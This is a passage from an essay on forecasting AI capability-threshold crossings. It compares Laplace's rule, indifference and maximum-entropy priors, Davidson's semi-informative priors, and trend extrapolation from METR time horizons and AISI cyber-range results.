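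After at least one success and one failure, this prior gives the observed frequency as the forecast. After ten cases with no crossing, the total weight near p = 0 is infinite, so the prior gives no proper forecast. The forecaster could exclude very small chances, but her cutoff would then determine the forecast, which is 0.024 if she excludes chances below one in a thousand and 0.009 if she excludes those below one in a million.

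| What the forecaster is indifferent over | Probability that the eleventh model crosses, after ten noes |
|---|---|
| Sequences of verdicts | 0.50 |
| The chance of crossing | 0.083 |
| The scale implied by Jeffreys's prior, for a fixed number of tests | 0.045 |
| The logarithm of the odds | None, but close to 0 with a very low cutoff |

Jaynes thought his prior suited someone who is not even sure that both outcomes are possible, and that a uniform prior over the chance suited someone who has been assured that they are. This distinction helps a forecaster only if she knows something about the threshold. For example, human researchers already do the work described in an automated-research threshold, which shows that the work is possible but not that any particular model could do it.

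Williamson thinks it is a mistake to look for the ability to learn in the prior. He makes the point by comparing his logic with that of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who proposed a whole family of rules. After c crossings in n tests, Carnap's probability for another crossing is

(c + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where λ controls how strongly the forecaster resists the data. After ten noes, λ = 1 gives 0.045, λ = 2 gives 0.083, λ = 10 gives 0.25, and an infinite λ leaves her at 1/2. Williamson complains that Carnap gave little guidance on choosing λ, and that his rules treat the cases as exchangeable even when they are not.

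Williamson instead puts the sample into the premises, which is how the ten noes became the interval from 0 to 0.26. This also answers Häggström's image, since someone who has seen three black quarters would add a premise about the fourth.

The upper bound still holds after a change of scale, because rejecting a chance of 0.3 is the same as rejecting odds of 3 to 7. But the data then affect the forecast only through the statistical interval. Indifference is used only to get from that interval to 0.26, and this step still depends on counting two outcomes rather than three or ten.

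### Indifference over arrival dates

People have also argued about entropy when forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for the funder Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI, a closely related milestone, would arrive. *Biological Anchors* (Scott Alexander, 2022) summarises her results as a 10% chance of arrival by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AGI sooner, attacked her method in an imaginary dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

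One of the characters, Humbali, claims that Yudkowsky should move towards later dates simply because he might be wrong. Someone who expects AGI before 2050 puts more probability on each of the coming years than Cotra does, so their distribution has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that any doubt Yudkowsky has about his own views should push him towards a higher-entropy distribution, and so towards a later median.

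Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would favor a median of 50,000 years from now, which has higher entropy still. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, entropy does rise with the median, from 3.7 at 10 years to 4.8 at 30 years and 12.2 at 50,000 years. But a median of 50,000 years implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali admits is overconfident. Humbali then argues instead that a median of about 30 years expresses as much uncertainty as anyone could reasonably have.

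A commenter on the dialogue traced Humbali's mistake to his base measure, which gives every year the same weight. Over an endless future those weights add up to infinity, so no distribution has the greatest entropy, because a forecaster can always raise it by spreading her probability over more years. Capping the future at some enormous date would make the total finite, but it would not justify the equal weights. Equal weights make sense for the cards in a shuffled deck because swapping their labels doesn't change how much anyone knows about the top card. But a forecaster knows a good deal about the chips and research staff available next year and almost nothing about those of the 2120s, so shifting all her probabilities a century later would produce a different forecast rather than redescribe the same ignorance. When Humbali retreats to 30 years, he is in effect using his own opinion as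 the base measure, and Yudkowsky has no reason to accept that as neutral.

This diagnosis seems correct, and using another time scale does not solve the problem. Suppose AGI will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now. A uniform prior gives only a 3% chance of arrival within 30 years, while a log-uniform prior gives 49% and has a median of 32 years. Humbali could have called either prior maximum entropy, and the log-uniform one would have given him roughly the median he wanted.

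Switching from dates to compute does not help either. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, estimates that effective compute, which includes gains from better algorithms, has recently grown 10.7-fold a year. If that continued, going from 10^26 to 10^29 operations would take about three years. A log-uniform prior over compute would spread the threshold crossing evenly over those years, but a uniform prior would put about 90% of the probability in the last one. The growth rate lets a forecaster convert between dates and compute, but it does not determine which of them to be indifferent over.

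Alexander now considers Cotra's date in the 2050s implausibly late. He mainly blames her estimate of algorithmic progress, which helped make her expected growth in effective compute, about 3.6-fold a year, far too low. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* puts more blame on her estimate of the compute AGI would need and maintains that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method stands. The dispute is about measurable quantities, and better figures moved the forecast earlier, whereas Humbali's appeal to entropy would have moved it later.

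### Can language decide which possibilities to treat alike?

Williamson argues that a forecaster should be indifferent over the basic possibilities that her own language can express. He considers this relatively unproblematic because languages evolve to help people describe and reason about the world efficiently, so a vocabulary carries implicit evidence about what the world is like. For instance, a language with dozens of words for snow indicates something about the local weather. Häggström calls this argument feeble. He points out that the world also shapes our dreams and prejudices, and that this is no reason to use them in our inferences.

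His dismissal is too quick in the case of compute. AI researchers usually talk about compute in powers of ten, and they have kept the habit because each multiplication of compute has tended to bring a comparable improvement. That is some reason to prefer the log-uniform prior to the uniform one. But a forecaster who can explain why the habit has lasted can state that explanation as a premise instead of relying on the language, and others can check whether it still holds.

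The vocabulary of capability thresholds is much weaker evidence. Companies have written it since 2023, and they chose the terms to mark how much harm a model could do, not to divide the future into equally likely parts. OpenAI's terms sort models into below High, High and Critical, so indifference would give Critical a probability of 1/3 before any tests. If a company had only one threshold, set at the Critical level, indifference would give it 1/2. People often name things because they matter, however rare they are. Doctors have names for thousands of rare diseases, and it would be a serious mistake to give each of them the same probability as good health.

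Williamson can partly answer this by citing theorems which show that, for a broad class of problems, adding new predicates to the language doesn't change the answers his logic gives. For example, if the forecaster learns the word "multilingual", her credence that the eleventh model crosses the threshold stays at 0.26.

But the theorems compare languages with the premisses held fixed, and adding some words also adds premisses. Suppose the developer's testers start to label failures as "narrow", "costly" or "unreliable". Any combination of these labels, including none, can apply to a model that falls short, but a model that crosses can't have any. The eleventh model then crosses in one basic possibility and falls short in eight. The most equivocal forecast drops from 0.26 to 1/9, or 0.11, although nobody has tested another model. Under Williamson's rule, the developer could make a dangerous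 crossing look less likely by describing failures in more detail.

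## Rules for events that have not happened yet

Forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession to assign a probability to an unprecedented event. The forecasting group Samotsvety, for example, used it to estimate the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. The rule gives some strange results when each trial is a year instead of a model, and forecasters have tried to fix it in two quite different ways.

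### Why ten noes give 1/12

Suppose every model has the same unknown chance p of crossing the threshold. A forecaster who follows Laplace starts by spreading her belief evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. Ten noes have probability (1 − p)^10, so after seeing them she weights each value of p by that amount. Her probability that the eleventh model crosses is the weighted average of p:

∫₀¹ p(1 − p)^10 dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^10 dp = (1/132) / (1/11) = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

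The same answer can be reached without calculus. Draw p at random between 0 and 1, then draw a number the same way for each model, and say that a model crosses if its number is below p. Ten noes mean that p is the lowest of the first eleven numbers. The eleventh model's number is the twelfth drawn, and the model crosses only if that number is the lowest of all twelve. Each of the twelve is equally likely to be the lowest, and the order of the first eleven doesn't affect the twelfth's rank, so the chance is 1/12.

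This argument also covers longer forecasts. Before any tests, the chance that the first n models all fail is 1/(n + 1). After n failures, the chance that the next m models also fail is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

The general formula, (s + 1)/(n + 2), works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the tests began. Jeffreys's prior amounts to half a success and half a failure, so it gives a probability of 0.5/11, or about 0.045, after ten failures.

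Laplace's and Jeffreys's numbers are averages over every possible chance, whereas Williamson's 0.26 is a 95% upper bound. A forecaster using Laplace's rule would be about 96% sure that the chance is below 0.26. More data would not reconcile the three numbers, because after a long run of n noes the bound is roughly 3/n, Laplace's answer is roughly 1/n and Jeffreys's is half of that. After a hundred noes they are about 0.030, 0.010 and 0.005.

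### The sunrise and its critics

*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the rule through a long argument about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. David Hume wrote in 1739 that anyone who called the next sunrise merely probable would look ridiculous. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, disagreed. He imagined someone newly arrived in the world who watches the sun come back day after day. Each return strengthens the newcomer's expectation without ever making it certain. Laplace later took recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise again.

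Laplace went on to say that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons, but the people who have mocked his calculation ever since have usually left this out. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan likewise described the rule's results as "merely minima" that other knowledge could raise. Laplace's figure was for someone who knows only a count of past cases, and most people who forecast AI know more than that.

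The rule also works for a finite number of trials and without a belief in physical chances. In 1799 Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier considered an urn with a fixed number of balls, where every possible mixture of colours is equally likely. They got Laplace's answer whatever the size of the urn. So if a developer will only ever release 20 models, a forecaster can treat every total from 0 to 20 crossings as equally likely and the order as uninformative. If none of the first ten models crosses the threshold, her probability that the eleventh will is 1/12.

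Unfortunately, Laplace's forecaster can never come to believe that a threshold is out of reach. After n failures, her probability that all N models in a series will fail is (n + 1)/(N + 1). With ten failures, that is 11% for a series of a hundred models and 1% for a thousand, and it approaches zero as the series grows. As Zabell points out, she assumed this at the start, because a uniform prior gives no weight to a success chance of exactly 0.

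In 1919, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested a remedy: give the extreme values some probability of their own. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% credence that no model can ever cross the threshold and otherwise follows Laplace. If the first ten models fail to cross, that credence rises to 55%, because Laplace's prior led her to expect an early crossing. Her forecast for the eleventh model is then 0.038, compared with 0.083 under Laplace's rule alone.

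Zabell considers the principle of indifference the rule's main weakness. Before the first observation, the rule assigns even odds to the sun rising. Even odds may sound tolerable for the first of ten AI models, but they do not for the first year of a research programme that could last a century.

### When the trials are years

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) shows how badly Laplace's rule works for AGI, which by his definition must cost no more than a human doing the same work. The field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth. If each year since then counts as a trial, someone applying the rule at the conference would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Jeffreys's prior lowers the ten-year figure only to 82%.

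This optimism carries over into later forecasts. Davidson compares it to looking at a building that has stood for a month and guessing that it will last about another month. That guess leaves out what everyone knows about buildings. If the building had stood for several centuries, that knowledge would matter much less, because the building's age would be the best evidence of how much longer it will last.

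The rule also gives different answers for different units of time. Suppose the invented developer released its ten models over two years and will keep up the same pace. The chance of a crossing within the next year then depends on what the forecaster counts:

| Unit of counting | Noes so far | Trials in the next year | Chance of a crossing within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
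| Models | 10 | 5 | 0.31 |
| Months | 24 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Days | 730 | 365 | 0.33 |

The gap can be wider when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts ten separate years and gets 10/21, or 0.48. They disagree because they unknowingly started with different priors. Before looking at any data, the seismologist who counts decades gave an earthquake-free decade a probability of 1/2, while the one who counts years gave it 1/11.

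### A rule that does not depend on the unit

Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to make the unit vanishingly small. Suppose nothing has happened for T years, and a forecaster divides that time into N equal slices. The next t years contain Nt/T slices of the same length. By the formula for longer forecasts, the chance that nothing happens in them is

(N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1).

As N grows, the two 1s stop mattering, and the chance approaches

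1/(1 + t/T).

After two years without a crossing, the chance of another year without one is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, so the chance of a crossing in that year is 1/3. The forecaster gives even odds that the event will happen within a further period as long as the wait so far.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula differently. Suppose someone looks at a process at a random moment between its start and its end, so that the fraction already elapsed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If T years have elapsed, more than t years remain only if that fraction is below T/(T + t). The chance of this is T/(T + t), or 1/(1 + t/T).

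The assumption that forecasters ask at a random point in the wait for an event is hard to defend for AI thresholds. People forecast a threshold when models seem to be approaching it, and developers write thresholds for abilities they expect to have to deal with. If so, forecasters are more likely to ask late in the wait than early.

Even without a fixed unit of time, the forecaster must still choose a prior. Sevilla and Erdil also approach the problem through the hazard rate, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens if it hasn't happened yet. They first try the log-uniform prior, which is proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, the chance of no events in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^(−S). This works when S is at least 1, but when S is 0 it gives a probability of 1 that the event will not happen, however long the forecast. They therefore add one imaginary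 event, which brings back 1/(1 + t/T).

Adding one event amounts to spreading belief evenly over λ. Adding half an event would also give the same forecast in years or months, with (1 + t/T)^(−1/2) as the chance of no crossing. For the developer with two years of no crossings, the chance of a crossing in the next year would fall from 33% to 18%. Requiring years and months to agree therefore fixes the shape of the formula but not the exponent, which makes almost a twofold difference here.

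The choice of method matters less when there are more past events. Sevilla and Erdil use their method to forecast earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile over the seven and a half years to 2030. Using the last three earthquakes, they get a 62% chance of another, compared with 76% from Laplace's rule applied to months. Using the last fourteen, they get 56%, compared with 60% from Laplace's rule applied to years. A capability threshold can be crossed for the first time only once, so a forecaster has to work with very few events, which is when the methods disagree most.

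Even the improved rule can mislead when the record is short. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 accepts that no Anthropic model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. If she starts the clock at Anthropic's first safety policy, in September 2023, she has 39 months without a crossing and a 24% chance of one in the next twelve. If she starts it in April 2026, when the company reworded the threshold, she has eight months and a 60% chance, even though the rewording didn't make any model more capable. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. They recommend a better-informed prior in such cases, such as Davidson's.

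### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson asked what someone should have believed about AGI in 2021 if she had been in isolation since 1956. Each year she learned how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived, but nothing about what the systems could do. After 64 years without AGI, and with 16 more to count, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1 − 65/81, or 20%.

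His main change was to replace the even odds on the first trial with a lower first-trial probability, which he chose by looking at comparable projects. Laplace's forecaster starts with one imaginary success in two imaginary trials. Davidson keeps the one success but puts it among X imaginary trials, so the first-trial probability is 1/X. After n real failures, there has been one success in X + n trials, and the chance that the next trial succeeds is

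1/(X + n).

With X = 300 and n = 64, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364. The chance of sixteen more years without it is

(363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379) = 363/379 ≈ 0.958,

because every number between 363 and 379 cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2%.

The formula shows how little the 64 years of failure changed the forecast. In the table below, the middle column gives the chance of success a forecaster would have assigned at the start to any sixteen-year period, and the last column gives the chance that remains after 64 failed years.

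| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 16 years | Chance in 16 years, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Failures greatly lower the estimate of a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule, because they contradict what she expected. Someone who always thought that AGI would take centuries finds 64 years of failure unsurprising and has little reason to change her mind. Davidson gives the example of ten dry days in an unfamiliar country, which lower one visitor's estimate of the chance of rain from 1/2 to 1/12, but another's only from 1/50 to 1/60.

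He concludes that, under his assumptions, past failures to build AGI cannot alone lower the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. This limits how far one can argue, as people sometimes do, that AGI must be unlikely soon because researchers have tried for so long and failed. Anyone who forecasts 1% must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Two other inputs matter less. One is the number of imaginary successes, which Davidson calls "virtual successes". It controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/X, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(X + n/v), where v is the number of virtual successes. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, fifty failures reduce the estimate to 1/600 when v is 0.1, but only to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson found the first drop far too large and the second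 too small, and settled on values between 0.5 and 1. He chose this range by intuition, and Sevilla and Erdil consider it the less well-motivated part of his method. But the choice hardly affects the result. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

The start date matters less than one might expect. People have tried to save themselves work for thousands of years, so the count could begin in 5000 BC, which lowers the forecast to 0.22%. But this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, all the years before 1956 amount to about 139 modern ones, and the forecast is 3.1%. Starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, gives 4.8%.

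### Where 1/300 came from

Because the data affect the forecast so little, it depends mainly on the first-trial probability. Davidson bases this probability on four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one to forecast.

He considers ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most informative class. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out fields that failed, he also makes a more conservative estimate of a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300. His optimistic estimate is a 50% chance within 50 years, which corresponds to 1/50. He thinks anything below 1/3,000 would be too pessimistic for a field with a record like that of modern science.

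Another reference class guards against overly optimistic estimates. Davidson supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had more than about a 1/100 chance of arriving each year, we should expect implausibly many to arrive per decade. He gets a similar ceiling, 1/130, by assuming that two technologies in history have transformed work and society.

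The best data come from mathematics. The research project AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson gives this reference class the least weight, because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

Davidson's preferred range for the first-trial probability is 1/1,000 to 1/100. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak, and says that a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. Varying the probability by a factor of three on either side of 1/300 moves the forecast from 1.6% to 8.9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, describes the framework as leaning "very heavily" on this one input, which rests on a subjective selection of reference classes. The criticism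 is fair, and Davidson says much the same, but Laplace's rule also assumes a first-trial probability, 1/2, with no comparable cases to support it.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for measuring research, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial. This reflects the idea that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

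He needed a way to carry over the figure of 1/300. Research effort in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he took that as the growth built into his original estimate. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about as many trials as two and a half ordinary years. The 64 failed years become roughly 160 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40 new attempts, so the chance of success is

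40/(299 + 160 + 40) ≈ 8%.

Faster growth adds failures as well as new attempts. When the first-trial probability is low, the extra failures offset little of the increase from the new attempts, and the forecast almost doubles.

The forecast rose again when Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. He had to guess how large an increase in compute is equivalent to doubling research effort. He based this on an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given image-recognition result 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. He also had to guess how much the largest training run would cost by 2036. The forecast was 7% if he assumed $100 million and 13% if he assumed $100 billion.

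He averaged these figures with others based on the computation done by brains and by evolution to get 15% overall. One of the models in this average assumes that AGI needs between 10^21 and 10^41 operations and gives each factor of ten the same probability, 1/20. If AGI doesn't arrive within the first factor of ten, the chance for the next is 1/19, then 1/18, and so on. Each failure makes success on the next attempt more likely, because the forecaster has assumed that success must come before a known limit. Under Laplace's rule and Davidson's, which assume no such limit, each failure makes success less likely.

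For his central estimate, Davidson gave 30% weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to how well each view had predicted the absence of AGI up to 2020. To show why the adjustment is needed, he imagines someone who thinks a button is equally likely to be always silent or to have a 50% chance of making a sound at each press. If she never adjusts those weights, she gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But she is also 50% sure that the button is always silent, so the chance can't be above 50%.

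The result was a probability of about 8% that AGI would arrive by 2036. His low estimate of 1% used a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and put no weight on compute. His high estimate of 18% used a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates and rapid growth in spending. Both estimates rely on the same observation, that AGI had not yet arrived. The eighteenfold difference between them comes from the analogies, the choice of trial and the forecasts of future effort.

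### Does the model have to be true?

One objection is that research is not a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. AGI could not have arrived in 1957, because too much had to come first. Davidson accepts this but replies that the framework need not be literally true, because one can ignore the assumption about trials and judge the framework's probabilities for how much effort AGI will take. If those look reasonable for someone who knows very little, it doesn't matter how he derived them.

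He tests this by supposing that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, which makes success in the early years very unlikely. If the chance of AGI within the first century is kept at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A model in which the steps must come in order also agrees with his original to within about a factor of two after the first few decades. By comparison, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 changes the forecast sixfold.

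This is a good defence of the formula's shape, but it depends on the forecaster not knowing how many achievements remain. Davidson starts from Laplace's even odds and calculates that a single achievement still incomplete after 64 years of work has a 20% chance of being complete by 2036. If two independent achievements remain, the chance that both will be complete by then is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. A small amount of information about progress can therefore change the answer far more than all 64 years of failure.

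Davidson left such information out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. He says his method is less useful when someone can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as with the growth in transistors per chip. Developers often have such measurements for capability thresholds, like the steadily rising scores in the invented example.

Another objection is that the method would make absurd events look likely. For example, it might imply that alchemists, after centuries of trying to turn lead into gold, would soon succeed. Davidson answers that alchemy would get an earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and more weight on being impossible. That avoids the absurd result only because the forecaster already knows that alchemy is hopeless and sets the inputs accordingly.

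A more practical problem for safety policies is that reference classes are coarse. Davidson admits that his judgements might not change if someone made the definition of AGI slightly easier or harder to meet. Two capability thresholds can differ by a single clause, such as one requiring the model to match researchers at a competitive cost, and that clause could decide whether this year's model crosses the threshold. Both would probably fall into the same reference class and get the same first-trial probability.

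The project left Davidson less willing to trust priors that appeal to "simplicity, symmetry, entropy maximization, or other theoretical virtues", and he recommends relying on several reference classes instead. He is surely right about the first trial, since even weak evidence about how long research projects take is better than a rule that gives a 50% chance of success in the first year.

### Forecasts since 2021

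Under Davidson's method, each year without AGI lowers the chance that it will arrive in the years that remain. He calculated in advance that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. If each calendar year counts as one trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%, if it has not arrived by the end of 2026.

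Informed opinion has moved in the opposite direction. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 was only 20%. By 2026, Alexander thought even Cotra's median of 2052 was implausibly late, and Cotra was arguing that Anthropic had already crossed her threshold for automated research.

These later views do not refute Davidson's starting point, because they rely on the kind of evidence he set aside. He expected people to update on it, and warned that his near-term figures ignored how capable current systems were. In 2021 he thought that accounting for this would mostly lower the forecast for the next few years, since systems were then far from AGI. By 2026 the same kind of evidence was raising near-term forecasts. A forecaster who records only whether AGI has arrived would have lowered her estimate in each of those years, because it had not.

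## Trends, and when indifference fails

A forecaster who plots the models' scores instead of counting failures may think, after each failure, that the next model is more likely to reach the threshold, because each model has fallen short by less than the one before.

### Extending the line to a threshold

To make a trend forecast, someone fits a line to a score that rises over time, extends it to the threshold, and spreads the crossing around that point to allow for error. In the invented example, the line through the ten scores, from 5 to 86, puts the eleventh model at 95 against a threshold of 90. Real scores don't sit exactly on a line. Suppose each one misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance of the eleventh score around 95 is then

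5² × (1 + 1/10 + 5.5²/82.5) ≈ 5² × 1.47,

where 5.5 is the eleventh model's distance from the middle of the series and 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the first ten. The 1 stands for the eleventh model's own scatter and the 1/10 for error in the height of the line. The last term is error in the slope, which grows with the square of the distance from the middle, so long extrapolations are much shakier than short ones. With a normal distribution, the chance that the eleventh model passes 90 is 80%. It would be 98% with a scatter of 2 points and 66% with a scatter of 10. For the same model, Laplace's rule gave 8% and Williamson's gave 26%.

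The best-known real score of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a capability threshold requires a horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. The distance is

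log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.63 doublings, and 2.63 × 3.6 ≈ 9.5 months,

which gives a date in early September 2027.

That date needs a margin of error, partly because METR scores a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and people differ. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months. If a forecaster treats that as one standard deviation and allows an error of 0.6 months in the doubling time, the crossing date has a standard deviation of about 4.6 months.

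The time-invariant rule, which uses only the length of the wait so far, gives quite different odds. Those odds also depend on whether one counts the wait from March 2025, when METR published the measure, or from early 2019, the date of the first models on METR's chart.

| Months from late November 2026 | Trend | Rule, counting from March 2025 | Rule, counting from early 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 13% | 3% |
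| 9.5 | 50% | 32% | 9% |
| 18 | 97% | 47% | 16% |

The rule sometimes gives a higher chance of crossing the threshold than the trend does. Counting from March 2025, this happens for the first three months, when a model would have to jump well ahead of the trend line to cross.

The trend figures are less exact than they look, because METR has changed its tasks and old and new horizons are not strictly comparable. An earlier revision, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The November tasks are different again. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and growth to 27 hours in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months instead of 3.6. At that pace the threshold is 11 months away.

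### What a count of noes leaves out

Laplace's rule assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the scores carries no information, and these scores are strong evidence against that assumption. If it held, ten different scores would come out in rising order only once in 10!, or about 3.6 million, tries. A forecaster who saw the same scores shuffled, with an average of 45.5 and a wide scatter, would give the next model roughly a 6% chance of passing 90, so the 80% estimate depends on their order.

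METR's record has the same feature. Of the 33 models with horizons on its original tasks, METR counted 17 as state of the art. A random sequence of 33 scores contains about four record-setters on average. METR favours strong models, which raises the count, but selection can't explain a gap this large, because a random sequence would need about 14 million models to average 17 record-setters.

A pass-or-fail record also leaves out how far each model fell short. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. A forecaster who sees only seven failures can't distinguish these attempts from seven that failed at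 the first step.

As time passes without a crossing, the hazard rate falls under the time-invariant rule and rises under the trend forecast. Under the time-invariant rule, the rate after a wait of T months is 1/T, which is 5% a month after 20 months and 3.4% after 29.5. Under the trend forecast for the 167-hour threshold, the rate is about 1% a month today and about 17% a month in September 2027 if no model has crossed by then.

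Which direction is right depends on the scores. If the best horizon in September is 150 hours, the missed date means little and a crossing is probably close. If it is still 40 hours, the trend has broken, and the forecaster should cut her estimate much more sharply than the rule prescribes.

### Thresholds that fall together

Developers watch several thresholds at once. Suppose there are five, each with a 30% chance of being crossed this year. If the crossings are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If either all five are crossed or none are, the chance is 30%.

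The truth is probably somewhere in between. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers cyberattack skill increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. The same gains would help a model do AI research. To model this, we can assign a probability of 0.3 to a general jump in ability. If each threshold is crossed with probability 0.8 when the jump comes and 0.086 when it doesn't, each overall chance stays at 0.3.

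| Relation between the five thresholds | At least one crossing | All five crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 0.2% |
| Linked by a general jump | 55% | 10% |
| All or none | 30% | 30% |

The maximum entropy principle doesn't help here, because it selects the first row. When someone knows only the separate chances of several events, the joint distribution with the greatest entropy makes the events independent. As with Häggström's black-and-white image, independence is a strong assumption, and here it is dangerous for planning. It overstates the chance that a developer will have to respond at all, but gives almost no probability to the developer needing five sets of safeguards in the same month.

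### From no successes to nothing but successes

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Zero Energy is a harder range than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. A setup error had given the models some extra starting access, and the network had no active defenders, but Sol's failures still show how much changed between models.

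A forecaster who had watched Sol fail twelve times and treated Astra's runs as further trials of the same process would use Laplace's rule to give Astra a 1/14 chance of succeeding on its first run. That is not absurd, but she would give eleven successes in a row a chance of about one in 2.5 million. Her mistake would be counting runs instead of models. Repeated runs of one model are close to exchangeable, but runs of two different models are not, so for predicting the next model, Astra's eleven successes are nearer to one case than to eleven.

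Part of the jump arises because an attacker on a range must complete a chain of steps, so small gains at each step multiply. With 32 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each one 90% of the time completes the whole chain in 3% of runs. At 98% a step it completes the chain in 52% of runs, and at 99.5% in 85%. Real models can retry and take other routes, but the effect is similar.

Graded tests of the same two models show a large but less abrupt change. On real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on easy challenges, and 17% and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier. A forecaster with scores like these would have had more warning than one who waited for a first success on Zero Energy, but could not have inferred from Sol's 17% that the next model would more than double it.

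A trend fitted to one test can be just as uninformative. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every environment in the test, while the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A forecaster fitting a line to this test in March would have had only scores near zero and no slope to extend. A broader measure of ability, which was already rising, would have given a better forecast.

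### The trend as a premiss

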